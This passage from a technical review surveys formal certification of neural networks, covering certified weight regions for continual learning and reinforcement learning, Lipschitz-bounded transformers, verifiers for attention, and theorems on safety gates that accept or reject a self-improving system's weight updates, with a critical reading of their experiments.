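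These accuracies appear only in graphs, but an ablation includes numbers for the second task in the class-incremental version. Inside an ordinary certified box, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the two new digits, which an unconstrained network learns easily. Freezing the 5% of weights most important to the first task before the search raised this to 39%. With a small sample of the next task's data, the search could freeze the 82.5% of weights least important to that task, and accuracy rose to 73%. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points, but they suggest that a certified box is much more useful to a developer who already has some data from the next task.

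In the language tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text, from five existing models. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to detect hate speech in one data set of online comments, certified a box for its weights, and then trained it on five other hate-speech data sets. The certificates guaranteed a substantial share of the original accuracy. Accuracy on the new data ranged from slightly below the baseline to above it. The baseline came from a single embedding model, so some of the differences may reflect the quality of the embeddings. A similar test moved sentiment classifiers from English to other languages, and the certified classifiers came close to EWC or occasionally beat it.

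These tests change only the last linear layer and keep the model that produces the embeddings frozen, so they don't certify the fine-tuning of a language model. Interval bounds are tightest for that layer, because each output's range is exact when the input is fixed. The remaining looseness comes from averaging over examples, since the weights that are worst for one example may not be worst for another.

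### Comparison with InterContiNet

The idea of training inside boxes of weights goes back to InterContiNet, introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). For each new task, the method trains the centre of a new box while keeping it inside the previous box. It then gives each weight the largest range that fits inside the previous box and shrinks the ranges until the worst-case accuracy over the new box reaches a chosen fraction of the current accuracy. On the first task of FashionMNIST, a data set of clothing images, the network's accuracy was 95.3%. With the fraction set to 95%, no later training inside the box could reduce it below 90.5%.

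The table gives the average accuracy over five tasks after training on the last one. "All at once" means ordinary training on the combined data.

| Method (Wołczyk and colleagues) | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, domain | CIFAR-10, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.27% | 64.58% | 19.01% | 64.74% | 69.22% | 15.56% |
| EWC | 97.01% | 76.90% | 18.90% | 67.33% | 70.26% | 11.83% |
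| LwF | 97.03% | 82.76% | 49.37% | 93.03% | 76.97% | 13.89% |
| InterContiNet | 98.93% | 77.77% | 40.73% | 72.64% | 69.48% | 19.07% |
| All at once | 99.74% | 99.03% | 98.49% | 93.11% | 90.54% | 82.72% |

InterContiNet matches or beats EWC in most columns, but LwF, which constrains outputs instead of weights, often does better. InterContiNet's certificates guarantee a chosen fraction of the network's accuracy, which was 80% or 90% on MNIST but 10% on CIFAR-10. A network with 95% accuracy on a two-class CIFAR-10 task is therefore guaranteed only 9.5%, far less than guessing would achieve.

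Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that InterContiNet looks for a valid box, not the largest one. In their MNIST tests its boxes tended to collapse, and on CIFAR-10 it was sensitive to its settings. They cite the learning rates in the original paper, which range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, as a sign of numerical trouble. Wołczyk and colleagues had found that the boxes still had room after five tasks, but on a different network, so part of the gap may come from tuning. The newer method was also faster. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, while InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 for the region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds.

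### SafeAdapt: certified regions for policies

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning. An agent that has learned a safe policy for one task must adapt to another without becoming unsafe on the first. The user supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. SafeAdapt lists every state with at least one unsafe action and certifies a box of policy weights within which the agent's preferred action in each of these states is safe. It then trains the policy on the new task with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and clips the weights to the box after every step.

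The search needs a smooth measure of safety, so it uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. A high total doesn't guarantee that the most likely action is safe. If two safe actions have probabilities 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the total is 0.61, but the unsafe action is the most likely. SafeAdapt therefore requires the total to exceed M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With M = 2, the safe actions together have more than two thirds of the probability, so at least one has more than a third, and the unsafe actions share less than a third.

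This guarantee is certain because the method checks every relevant state rather than a sample. The method requires a finite number of states and actions, an agent that always takes its preferred action, and at least one safe action in every state. Unlike REVEL, it needs no shield while the agent runs and no formula for the dynamics, but someone must still know which actions are dangerous.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds and report averages over ten runs. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, whose positions change.

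| Environment and method (Anisimov and colleagues) | Critical states safe, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, no update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
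| Poisoned Apple 5×5, no update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt kept the old task safe and learned the new one as well as unconstrained training did. Its certificate doesn't cover success at the old task, and in Poisoned Apple the reward on that task fell by more than half. The unconstrained agent also avoided every poisoned apple in practice, so the certificate mattered only for states that agent didn't visit.

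The constraint began to lower performance on larger lakes with a different layout. With an 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt's average reward on the new task was 0.88, compared with 1.00 for the unconstrained agent, which by then acted safely in only 49% of the old task's critical states. Each episode earns 0 or 1, so 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs, although the paper mentions ten. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every grid size and left the size of the certified region for later work.

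### Running out of room

Deeper networks leave less room for each weight to change, even if the bounds are exact. Suppose a network is a chain of units that each multiply their input by a weight of 1. If the output must keep at least half its value and every weight can fall by the same percentage, a single unit allows a fall of 50%, ten units allow 6.7% each and fifty allow 1.4%. Interval bounds are also loose, and the looseness grows with each layer. A change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search gives early weights very narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers can end up effectively frozen. Their method can in principle handle a network of any size, but most of the network may be unable to learn.

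Other methods try to avoid passing bounds through the whole network. *HINT* (2024) places the intervals on the small input of a second network, which generates the weights of the first. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues don't consider it strictly sound, because nothing firmly limits changes to the second network. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) records the range of activations that old tasks produced in the classifier layers and penalises updates that change a layer's output within that range. The paper proves a limit on how much each layer's output can drift, but the proof covers only the classifier, not the network below it.

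Each added task also shrinks the region. Suppose the first toy task allows both biases to lie between −0.25 and 0.25, and training moves them to b1 = −0.2 and b2 = 0.1. If a second task allows b1 from −0.3 to −0.1 and b2 from 0 to 0.2, the intersection runs from −0.25 to −0.1 for b1 and from 0 to 0.2 for b2, which is 12% of the first box's area. An intersection is never larger than the boxes that form it, so a long series of updates eventually leaves little or no freedom to learn. Wołczyk and colleagues found that InterContiNet could still learn at the end of a series of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, but the guarantee was again very weak, at 5% of each task's accuracy.

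Certifying a new region around the current weights can restore room for updates. At b1 = −0.2 and b2 = 0.1, the first task's interval bound is 0.4, so a new box around these weights can extend almost 0.2 in each direction. This lets b1 fall nearly to −0.4, which was outside the old box. By certifying a new box after each move, a developer could move the weights much further than any single box allows.

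Certifying a new region requires data from the old tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a version that stores examples. If the network can't reach a target accuracy on the new task, it draws 200 stored examples from each old task, certifies a new region around the current weights and continues training. With the largest store, 15,000 examples, it beat A-GEM, a standard method that also replays old data, on class-incremental MNIST.

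Sampling error limits this approach as well. With 200 examples, the correction at 95% confidence is 8.7 percentage points. Each new region also adds another chance of error. Being 95% confident in 100 successive regions, each checked on 1,000 fresh examples, requires a correction of 6.2 points, compared with 3.9 for one region. Reusing the same stored examples makes the error harder to bound, because the weights and the regions then both depend on them.

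## Language models trained under a Lipschitz bound

Certified regions of weights leave a deep network little room to learn. A Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, is easier to maintain because it can be computed from the sizes of the weight matrices, without running a verifier. If training keeps those sizes under fixed limits, the same bound covers every version of the network, so no proof has to be redone after an update. SortNet uses such a fixed bound to certify image classifications. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models and measures the resulting loss in accuracy.

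### From one layer to the whole network

Lipschitz bounds multiply when one function feeds another, and add when a network sums the outputs of two functions. The bound of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Newhouse and colleagues rescale this norm for the width of the layer. They measure a vector's size by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and take the largest RMS over all tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads.

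Ten layers that can each at most double a difference have a combined bound of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The true maximum may be much lower, because a layer may shrink the differences that the previous layer stretches most.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also has residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. If a block has a bound of 1, the sum has a bound of 2, and 24 such connections in a row give 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues follow earlier work that replaces the sum with a weighted average:

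```
(1 − α)·x + α·block(x),   with α = 1/24 for 24 connections
```

Each connection then multiplies the bound by 1 + α·(L − 1), where L is the block's own bound. If L is 1 for every block, the total stays at 1 at any depth. If L is 2 for every block, the total is about 2.7. Averaging would therefore keep the bound from blowing up with depth if L stayed the same from block to block, but in attention layers L grows.

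### Why standard attention has no bound

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores every pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. For each token, the softmax function turns the scores for its query into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values under those weights.

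Suppose a token with query q attends to two others, one whose key and value are both c and one whose key and value are both −c. The output is c·tanh(q·c), and its slope at q = 0 is c². If c is 10, a small change in a query near 0 changes the output by about 100 times as much, and if c is 100, the factor is about 10,000. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz bound covers every input.

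A bound does exist once something limits the size of the vectors. Newhouse and colleagues prove that attention has the bound

```
max( 1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖) )
```

where the three terms are the largest RMS sizes of the values, queries and keys. In the small example the formula gives c², which is exact. The proof requires dividing each score by the vector length d, whereas standard attention divides by √d. The standard choice suits random vectors, whose products are typically about √d, but two aligned vectors can have a product as large as d. The new design also divides the output by 3, because every token feeds the query, the key and the value at once. If distance is instead measured over the whole text, the bound for attention also grows with the square root of the text's length, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes.

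Layer normalization also had to be removed. It divides a token's values by their standard deviation, so it can amplify a change without limit when the values are nearly equal, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. But it also resets the size of the activations at every layer. Without it, the activations can grow from block to block, and attention's Lipschitz bound grows with the square of their size.

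The limit on weight norms greatly affects the Lipschitz bound. If every weight matrix has a norm of 16, the composition rules let each pair of attention and feed-forward blocks enlarge the activations by a factor of about 47. Multiplying the bounds of all 24 blocks gives roughly 10²⁷⁴, and attention accounts for about 262 of the 274 orders of magnitude. Newhouse and colleagues report 10²⁶⁴ for a model trained at this limit. If every norm is 1, the activations cannot grow, and the bound is about 8, the factor that multiplies the model's final scores.

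### Keeping the weights inside the limit

For a bound to hold throughout training, the optimizer must not push any weight matrix past its spectral norm limit. AdamW, the usual optimizer, puts no fixed limit on the spectral norm of an update. The newer Muon reshapes each update so that it stretches all directions by about the same amount, then multiplies it by the learning rate η, so one step can raise a matrix's spectral norm by at most about η.

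With Muon, even ordinary weight decay sets a hard limit on the norm of a weight matrix. Weight decay multiplies the norm w by 1 − λη at each step, and the update adds at most η. The two balance when w·(1 − λη) + η = w, which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 stays below 10.

Newhouse and colleagues also tested correcting the weights after every training step, much as other methods move them back into a certified box. *Spectral normalization* scales down the whole matrix, while their own method, *spectral capping*, lowers only the stretch factors above the limit. If a matrix stretches one direction by 20 and another by 1, and the limit is 16, normalization changes these factors to 16 and 0.8, and an ideal cap changes them to 16 and 1. Computing the cap exactly would be slow, so they approximate it with polynomials and prove that the approximation respects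 the limit when training uses Muon. In the largest runs, norms exceeded their limits by about 10% under a fast version of spectral normalization, so a valid bound has to use the norms of the actual weights, not the intended limits.

In 2,400 small training runs, Muon gave both lower loss and smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two image classifiers reached the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the one trained with Muon and capping had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The Muon classifier kept more of its accuracy under attack, which supports the link between a low bound and robustness.

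### How accuracy falls with the bound

A transformer trained on Shakespeare's text performed well even under a small Lipschitz bound. With 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, it predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline with a larger network, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned. With a bound of 6, the loss fell to 1.20.

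The larger test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of about GPT-2's size on internet text as quickly as possible. The models in the table have 145 million parameters, and accuracy is the share of next tokens they predict correctly.

| Model (Newhouse and colleagues) | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
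| Weight limit 1, normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight limit 8, exact-style cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Weight limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight limit 16, normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, an earlier design | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

With a bound of 10, the model's accuracy is nearly 50% lower than the baseline's. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Longer training might narrow the gap, since this model was trained on only a quarter as many tokens as the one that matched the baseline. The table includes no models with bounds between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so it does not show how accurate a model with a bound of 1,000 would be.

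Limiting the weights kept training stable, a benefit that doesn't depend on the size of the bound. The redesigned model has no layer normalization, and it diverged when trained without the limits.

### What a bound of 10 or 10²⁶⁴ proves

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, if the embedding of each input token changes by at most 0.001 in RMS size, the scores for the next token change by at most 0.01 in RMS size. Because there are about 50,000 scores, a single score could still change by about 2.2, so the bound guarantees that the top choice stays the same only if its lead is large. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their language models.

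Text also changes in discrete steps, such as when one word replaces another. Embeddings in this model can be up to 2 apart, so under the bound a single replacement could change the scores by up to 20. But the RMS size of the scores never exceeds about 8, so any two outputs differ by at most about 16 regardless of the bound. The bound is informative only when the two words have embeddings close together.

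A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is valid but useless as a certificate. It guarantees that the scores stay within 1 of their original values only if the input moves by at most 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the guarantee covers only the unperturbed input.

The bound does not prove that the model is fragile, because the model's real sensitivity may be far lower. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, whereas the composition rules allow activations of around 10²⁰. However, ordinary text is weak evidence about the worst case, and computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter bounds to future work.

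### Bounded transformers since 2025

Later work has improved control of the weights more than the certificates. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that Muon with weight decay keeps the norm of every matrix below a fixed limit, and multiplies these limits to get a bound for the whole network. Norms can still drift when the constraint is insufficient. *Muown* (2026) found that they grew systematically under Muon in a model with 500 million parameters, and that freezing the size of each matrix row stopped the growth. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) returns weight matrices to a fixed spectral norm during training. Moonshot AI's MuonClip limits query and key weights to stop attention scores from exploding in a model with a trillion parameters. These methods aim at stable training, and even if each matrix has a fixed norm, the bounds still multiply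 across layers.

Image transformers have had the same difficulty. *CertViT* (2023) reported that simply enforcing a low Lipschitz constant left both their natural and certified accuracy very low, and *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* found that Lipschitz transformers did no better than Lipschitz residual networks. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) concludes that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification.

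### Checking transformers after training

Another approach leaves the architecture alone and computes bounds for particular inputs. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* applied interval training to text classifiers in 2019. If an attacker may replace a word only with listed alternatives, the embeddings of those alternatives fit inside a box, which can be propagated through the classifier like the box around an image.

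Interval bounds are loose on attention because it multiplies two quantities that both vary. For x and y between 0 and 1, the product x·y is at most x and at most y. An earlier verifier always used the same one of these two upper bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines them. The smaller of x and y equals x − ReLU(x − y), so the new verifier can bound this ReLU from below by a line with an adjustable slope α, as α-CROWN does. This gives the upper bound (1 − α)·x + α·y. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.09, and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

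The experiments covered sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a four-layer model with about 14 million parameters. The property to verify was that the label stays the same when one word's embedding moves within a given distance. The method proved this for distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier did on six-layer models and about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT, but it made little difference on one-layer models.

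Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, certified the attention heads of a larger model, GPT-2 small, one at a time. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads, which compute attention in parallel. He proved that an algorithm can find a head's exact worst case in polynomial time if the query is fixed, but that the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query also varies within a box. The softmax therefore isn't what makes a head hard to certify.

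His method bounds all the products in a head together. When every token a head reads could move by 0.2% of its size, the bound exceeded the largest output found by at most 10% of the range over which the output could move. Interval bounds typically exceeded it by 5.7 to 19 times that range. CROWN came closer, but its excess was still 4 to 22 times that of his method, depending on the setting.

This precision takes a lot of computing time. With a varying query, one certificate took a median of 22 seconds for a head reading five tokens and 382 seconds for one reading thirteen. At 382 seconds per head, checking all 144 heads once on a single prompt would take about 15 hours on the four processor threads he used. Each certificate limits the output in only one direction.

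Ataei does not yet have a method for combining results about individual heads into a proof about the whole model. Verifiers that bound one operation at a time add up worst cases that no single input produces together, which is also why intervals failed on the original toy network. For the nonlinear part of a GPT-2 block, he predicted that this would make the bounds a median of 140 times too large, and CROWN's actual bounds were even looser. His formula for a head's accuracy is differentiable almost everywhere, so a developer could add it to the training loss. He suggests doing this to measure how much accuracy a certifiable transformer must give up, but has not run the experiment.

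Sampling offers a weaker guarantee. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify language models against synonym substitutions by combining the answers to many altered prompts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses attackers who tamper with the training data, and extends certificates to generated text and the tools an agent calls.

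### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A verifier can also use knowledge of how a network computes its answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers and used such knowledge to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. These bounds apply to the whole task, unlike local robustness, which concerns only inputs near a given one.

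The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, that takes 16.8 million runs, and each additional number in the input multiplies the total by 64. Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs by reverse-engineering the weights. For instance, if an analysis shows that attention gives more weight to larger numbers, a proof can bound how far the weights depart from that pattern and cover many inputs at once. They wrote 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it gave a tighter bound on accuracy.

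The strategies were applied to models trained from 151 random starting points. The same method of constructing a proof can work after a network's weights change, as long as the new network solves the task in the same way. An update that changed the mechanism would require a new explanation.

Scaling is difficult because no explanation accounts for every detail of the weights. The proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is unexplained, and the resulting errors compound through the computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to test explanations, since a better explanation should allow a tighter or shorter proof.

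### The size gap

Parameter counts mean little without the property proved, so the table gives both.

| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare transformer (Newhouse and colleagues) | 2 million | A bound below 2 for all inputs |
| TinyBERT (Liu and colleagues) | About 14 million | Sentiment label when one word's embedding moves slightly |
| GPT-2 small (Ataei) | About 124 million | One attention head at a time |
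| Internet-text transformer (Newhouse and colleagues) | 145 million | A bound of 10 for all inputs, at 21% accuracy |
| *LipNeXt* | 1–2 billion | Image label under small changes to the pixels |

TinyBERT is the largest language model in the table that combines good accuracy with a proof about its final output. Kimi K2, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, about 70,000 times as many as TinyBERT. It activates 32 billion of them at a time, which is still about 2,300 times TinyBERT's size. The 145-million-parameter model is closer, at about 1/6,900 of Kimi K2's size, but it has lost much of its ability to predict text. The gap to the newest models from leading companies is harder to state because the companies often don't publish their sizes.

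The gap in size is much smaller for image networks, since Kimi K2 has 500 to 1,000 times as many parameters as LipNeXt. LipNeXt avoids the problem with attention by using shifts to move information between parts of a picture, and shifts cannot enlarge a difference between two inputs.

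## Formal arguments for limiting what a self-improving system may become

Keeping a model formally verifiable has so far meant making it smaller or less accurate, so the developers of a self-improving system would need a strong reason to accept this. Two recent sets of theorems offer one. The conclusion in both is that when a system repeatedly proposes changes to itself, something must limit those changes.

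### Two conditions on a gate

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint by a single author, models a system that proposes new weights at every step. A full safety check takes too long to run each time, so a cheaper gate accepts or rejects each proposal. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate. Scrivens sets two conditions:

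```
δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …        is finite
TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + …  is infinite
```

The first condition limits the total risk, because the sum bounds the expected number of unsafe changes the gate ever accepts. A gate with a constant error rate, such as one that wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes, fails this condition because its expected number of mistakes keeps growing. The second condition excludes a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything.

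To satisfy the first condition, the gate has to become stricter over time, so it also rejects more safe changes. Scrivens's main theorem describes how quickly this happens if the gate's only input is a numerical summary of the proposed weights, called *features*, and the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap. Overlap means that any set of feature values with positive probability among safe changes also has positive probability among unsafe ones.

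### The bound and its proof

Let ρ(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the feature value x occurs among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Let A be the set of values that the gate accepts, and write P⁻ for probabilities among unsafe changes, so that δ = P⁻(A). The true positive rate is the integral of ρ over A. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the integral of a product by a product of two other integrals, gives for any α above 1:

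```
TPR = ∫ over A of ρ dP⁻
    ≤ ( ∫ ρ^α dP⁻ )^(1/α) · P⁻(A)^(1 − 1/α)
    = C · δ^β,     with β = 1 − 1/α
```

C depends only on how different the two distributions are, and the bound requires C to be finite. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. Under the bound, a gate that accepts 0.1% of unsafe changes (δ = 0.001) can accept at most 2.7% of safe ones. The best possible gate at that δ accepts 1.8%. Reducing δ by a factor of 1,000 lowers the limit on TPR by a factor of 100.

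If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p above 1, the limits on TPR also have a finite sum, provided C is finite for a large enough α. For δₙ = 0.01/n² in the bell-curve example, they add up to about 0.45, so even if every proposal were safe, the system would accept fewer than one change on average over an endless run.

The impossibility does not cover every schedule of risk. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n·ln²n), the total risk is still finite. For the two bell curves, the best gate's TPR exceeds δₙ by a factor of roughly e^√(2·ln n), which eventually outgrows ln²n, so the accepted safe changes add up to infinity and the gate meets both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges this exception and relies on a second result for a fixed number of steps. With N steps and a total risk budget B, the best strategy is to spread the budget evenly, which gives at most

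```
N · TPR(B/N)
```

accepted safe changes, where TPR(δ) is the rate of the best possible gate. For the bell curves and a budget of 1, this is 9 changes in 100 steps and about 87 in a million. Scrivens contrasts the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate based on proof.

The slow growth from 9 to 87 depends on the bell-curve assumption. If the best gate had TPR = √δ instead, the same formula would allow 1,000 changes in a million steps. The example also assumes a larger separation than has been measured in three simulated robots. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations for them, and at 0.09 the formula allows fewer than two changes in a million steps.

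### The ball around verified weights

The proposed way out starts from weights θ₀ that a full check has shown to be safe with some margin m. For a robot, m could be the smallest distance to any obstacle over a fixed list of journeys. Suppose L is a Lipschitz bound with respect to the weights, so that moving the weights by a distance of 1 shifts the robot's path by at most L. The gate accepts new weights θ only if

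```
‖θ − θ₀‖ < r,   with r = m/L
```

The test needs to measure only one distance, and any change it accepts shifts the path by less than L·r = m. The robot therefore still misses every obstacle on those journeys, so δ is zero.

In the toy network, the smallest margin over the box is 0.5. Changing the two biases by b1 and b2 changes the margin by at most |b1| + |b2|, which is at most √2 times the distance moved. The certified ball therefore has radius 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. It is a certified parameter region, like the locally invariant domains of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, but round instead of box-shaped. The box of half-width 0.25 that interval bounds certified for the rewritten network fits exactly inside it.

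### When the overlap disappears

The ball test is itself a rule that accepts some weights and rejects others, although Scrivens presents the result as a divide between classification, which must fail, and verification, which can succeed. If the overlap assumption held, the inequality would apply to the ball test too. The test is exempt only because it uses the full weights. Unsafe weights never lie inside the ball and safe ones do, so the assumption is false. A trained classifier that accepted only points inside the ball would also have δ = 0.

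The case for overlap is reasonable if the gate sees only a few summary numbers, since many networks share them and some of those networks may be unsafe. It does not carry over to the full weights, because every network close enough to one with a positive margin is also safe. The theorem therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a gate can't be both safe and useful forever if its information never singles out a region where everything is safe. A proof is one way to identify such a region. Scrivens's own list of exceptions includes cases where the gate can tell safe and unsafe changes apart perfectly, and cases where updates are restricted in advance to a verified set of weights.

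The companion paper tests 18 classifiers as gates on a controller with 240 weights, and all of them fail the two conditions. One neural network classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly, yet on new changes its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true positive rates to 66. At least twelve of the classifiers read all 240 weights, and the theorem probably doesn't explain their failures. Even 1,000 examples are probably too few to learn the boundary of a safe region in 240 dimensions.

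### The steps have to be tiny

A gate that accepts only changes inside a ball accepts very few random changes in many dimensions unless they are small. If random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of d weights, the whole change has a length of about σ·√d. For the 240-weight controller and σ = 0.01, that is 0.155, about 21 times the ball's radius of 0.0073 in the main experiment. In the comparison with other gates at this step size, the ball accepted no changes. A shield that could consult the full safety check accepted safe changes whose rates added up to 78, with no false acceptances. The ball did better only with smaller steps, accepting all 500 proposals.

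The figures of 500,000 and 87 describe different streams of proposals. The first applies when steps are small enough for about half of them to land inside the ball, and the second applies when safe and unsafe changes overlap by a fixed amount. With the small steps behind the first figure, almost every proposal may be safe, so a gate that accepted everything might make few mistakes.

Larger networks need even smaller steps. The companion paper reports that the required σ falls roughly as 1/√d, from 0.0069 for 84 weights to 0.00018 for 17,408. Those values use Lipschitz constants estimated from samples. For the largest controller, the estimate is 8.5, while the analytical bound that Scrivens presents as provable is 6,533. Using the analytical bound shrinks the radius and the permitted step by another factor of about 770. The claim that δ = 0 holds unconditionally up to 17,408 weights applies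 only to this smaller ball.

The ball also limits the total change, since all 500,000 accepted proposals lie within a distance r of the starting weights. The second condition counts each of them whether or not it improved anything. When Scrivens followed the performance gradient inside one ball instead of adding noise, the controller's score rose by 2.95% and the weights ended at 95% of the radius, the limit set by the procedure.

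### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens applied the gate to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to show that it can work on a language model. The experiment froze those parameters and varied only the 147,456 weights of small added matrices called LoRA adapters. After 30 training steps, the model had a perplexity of 16.3, meaning that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The experiment defined "safe" as a perplexity below 32.6, twice that value. This definition covers only how well the model predicts text, so a fluent model that gives dangerous advice could meet it.

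Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant in this test, without proving it, from 100 random directions at seven distances. Multiplied by a safety factor of 5, the estimate was 0.168. The formula m/L then gives a radius of 16.31/0.168, or about 97, but Scrivens used 2.53, half the length of the weight vector, "for meaningful demonstration". All 50 random changes inside this smaller ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were not. If the estimated constant were valid, no unsafe change could lie within a distance of 97. So either those eight changes were more than 38 times as far away as the edge of the smaller ball, or the constant was too small even with its safety factor.

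Inside the ball, the margin never fell below 16.26, which Scrivens takes as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is tight. But perplexity rose by only about 0.05, while the bound allowed about 0.43. Random changes are also a mild test, because with 147,456 weights a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the few directions that would harm the model most. An optimizer may move straight along one of them.

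The preprint also gives a formula for computing a Lipschitz constant without sampling. For GPT-2, it yields a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for about 3.5 training steps. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, the radius is 0.00011, enough for 2.3 steps. Even these radii are probably too large. The derivation multiplies each layer's effect by the amount that all later layers can amplify it, but the published radii omit this factor and equal 0.3 divided by the product of the number of layers and the per-layer constant. Newhouse and colleagues showed with their bounded transformers that amplification across layers can be by far the largest part of a Lipschitz bound.

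### Chaining balls together

The companion paper addresses the limit on total change by chaining balls. The system improves within one ball until it has used up its steps. The full safety check then measures the margin of the best weights found and estimates a new Lipschitz constant, and these define the next ball. Between full checks, the system only has to measure distances, which takes 0.01 milliseconds for the 240-weight controller, compared with 410 for the full check.

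Using ten balls improved that controller's score by 10.4%, compared with 2.95% for one. But as the optimizer made the controller faster or more accurate, it also moved it closer to the obstacles. In the published run, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the ball radius from 0.050 to 0.007. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the radius instead grew from 0.07 to 0.78. "Safe" there meant an average reward of at least −20, so a higher reward tended to widen the margin.

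When Scrivens placed obstacles in the arm's way, the chain nearly stopped advancing. The first five balls moved the weights 0.29 from the start, and the next five moved them only 0.03 further, with the margin down to 0.001. In one of five repeated runs, the gate accepted six unsafe changes. A sound test would have rejected them, so at least one of the estimated radii was too large. Chaining therefore lets the weights move far from the start only where the margin stays large enough, and each new ball needs another full check and another valid Lipschitz bound.

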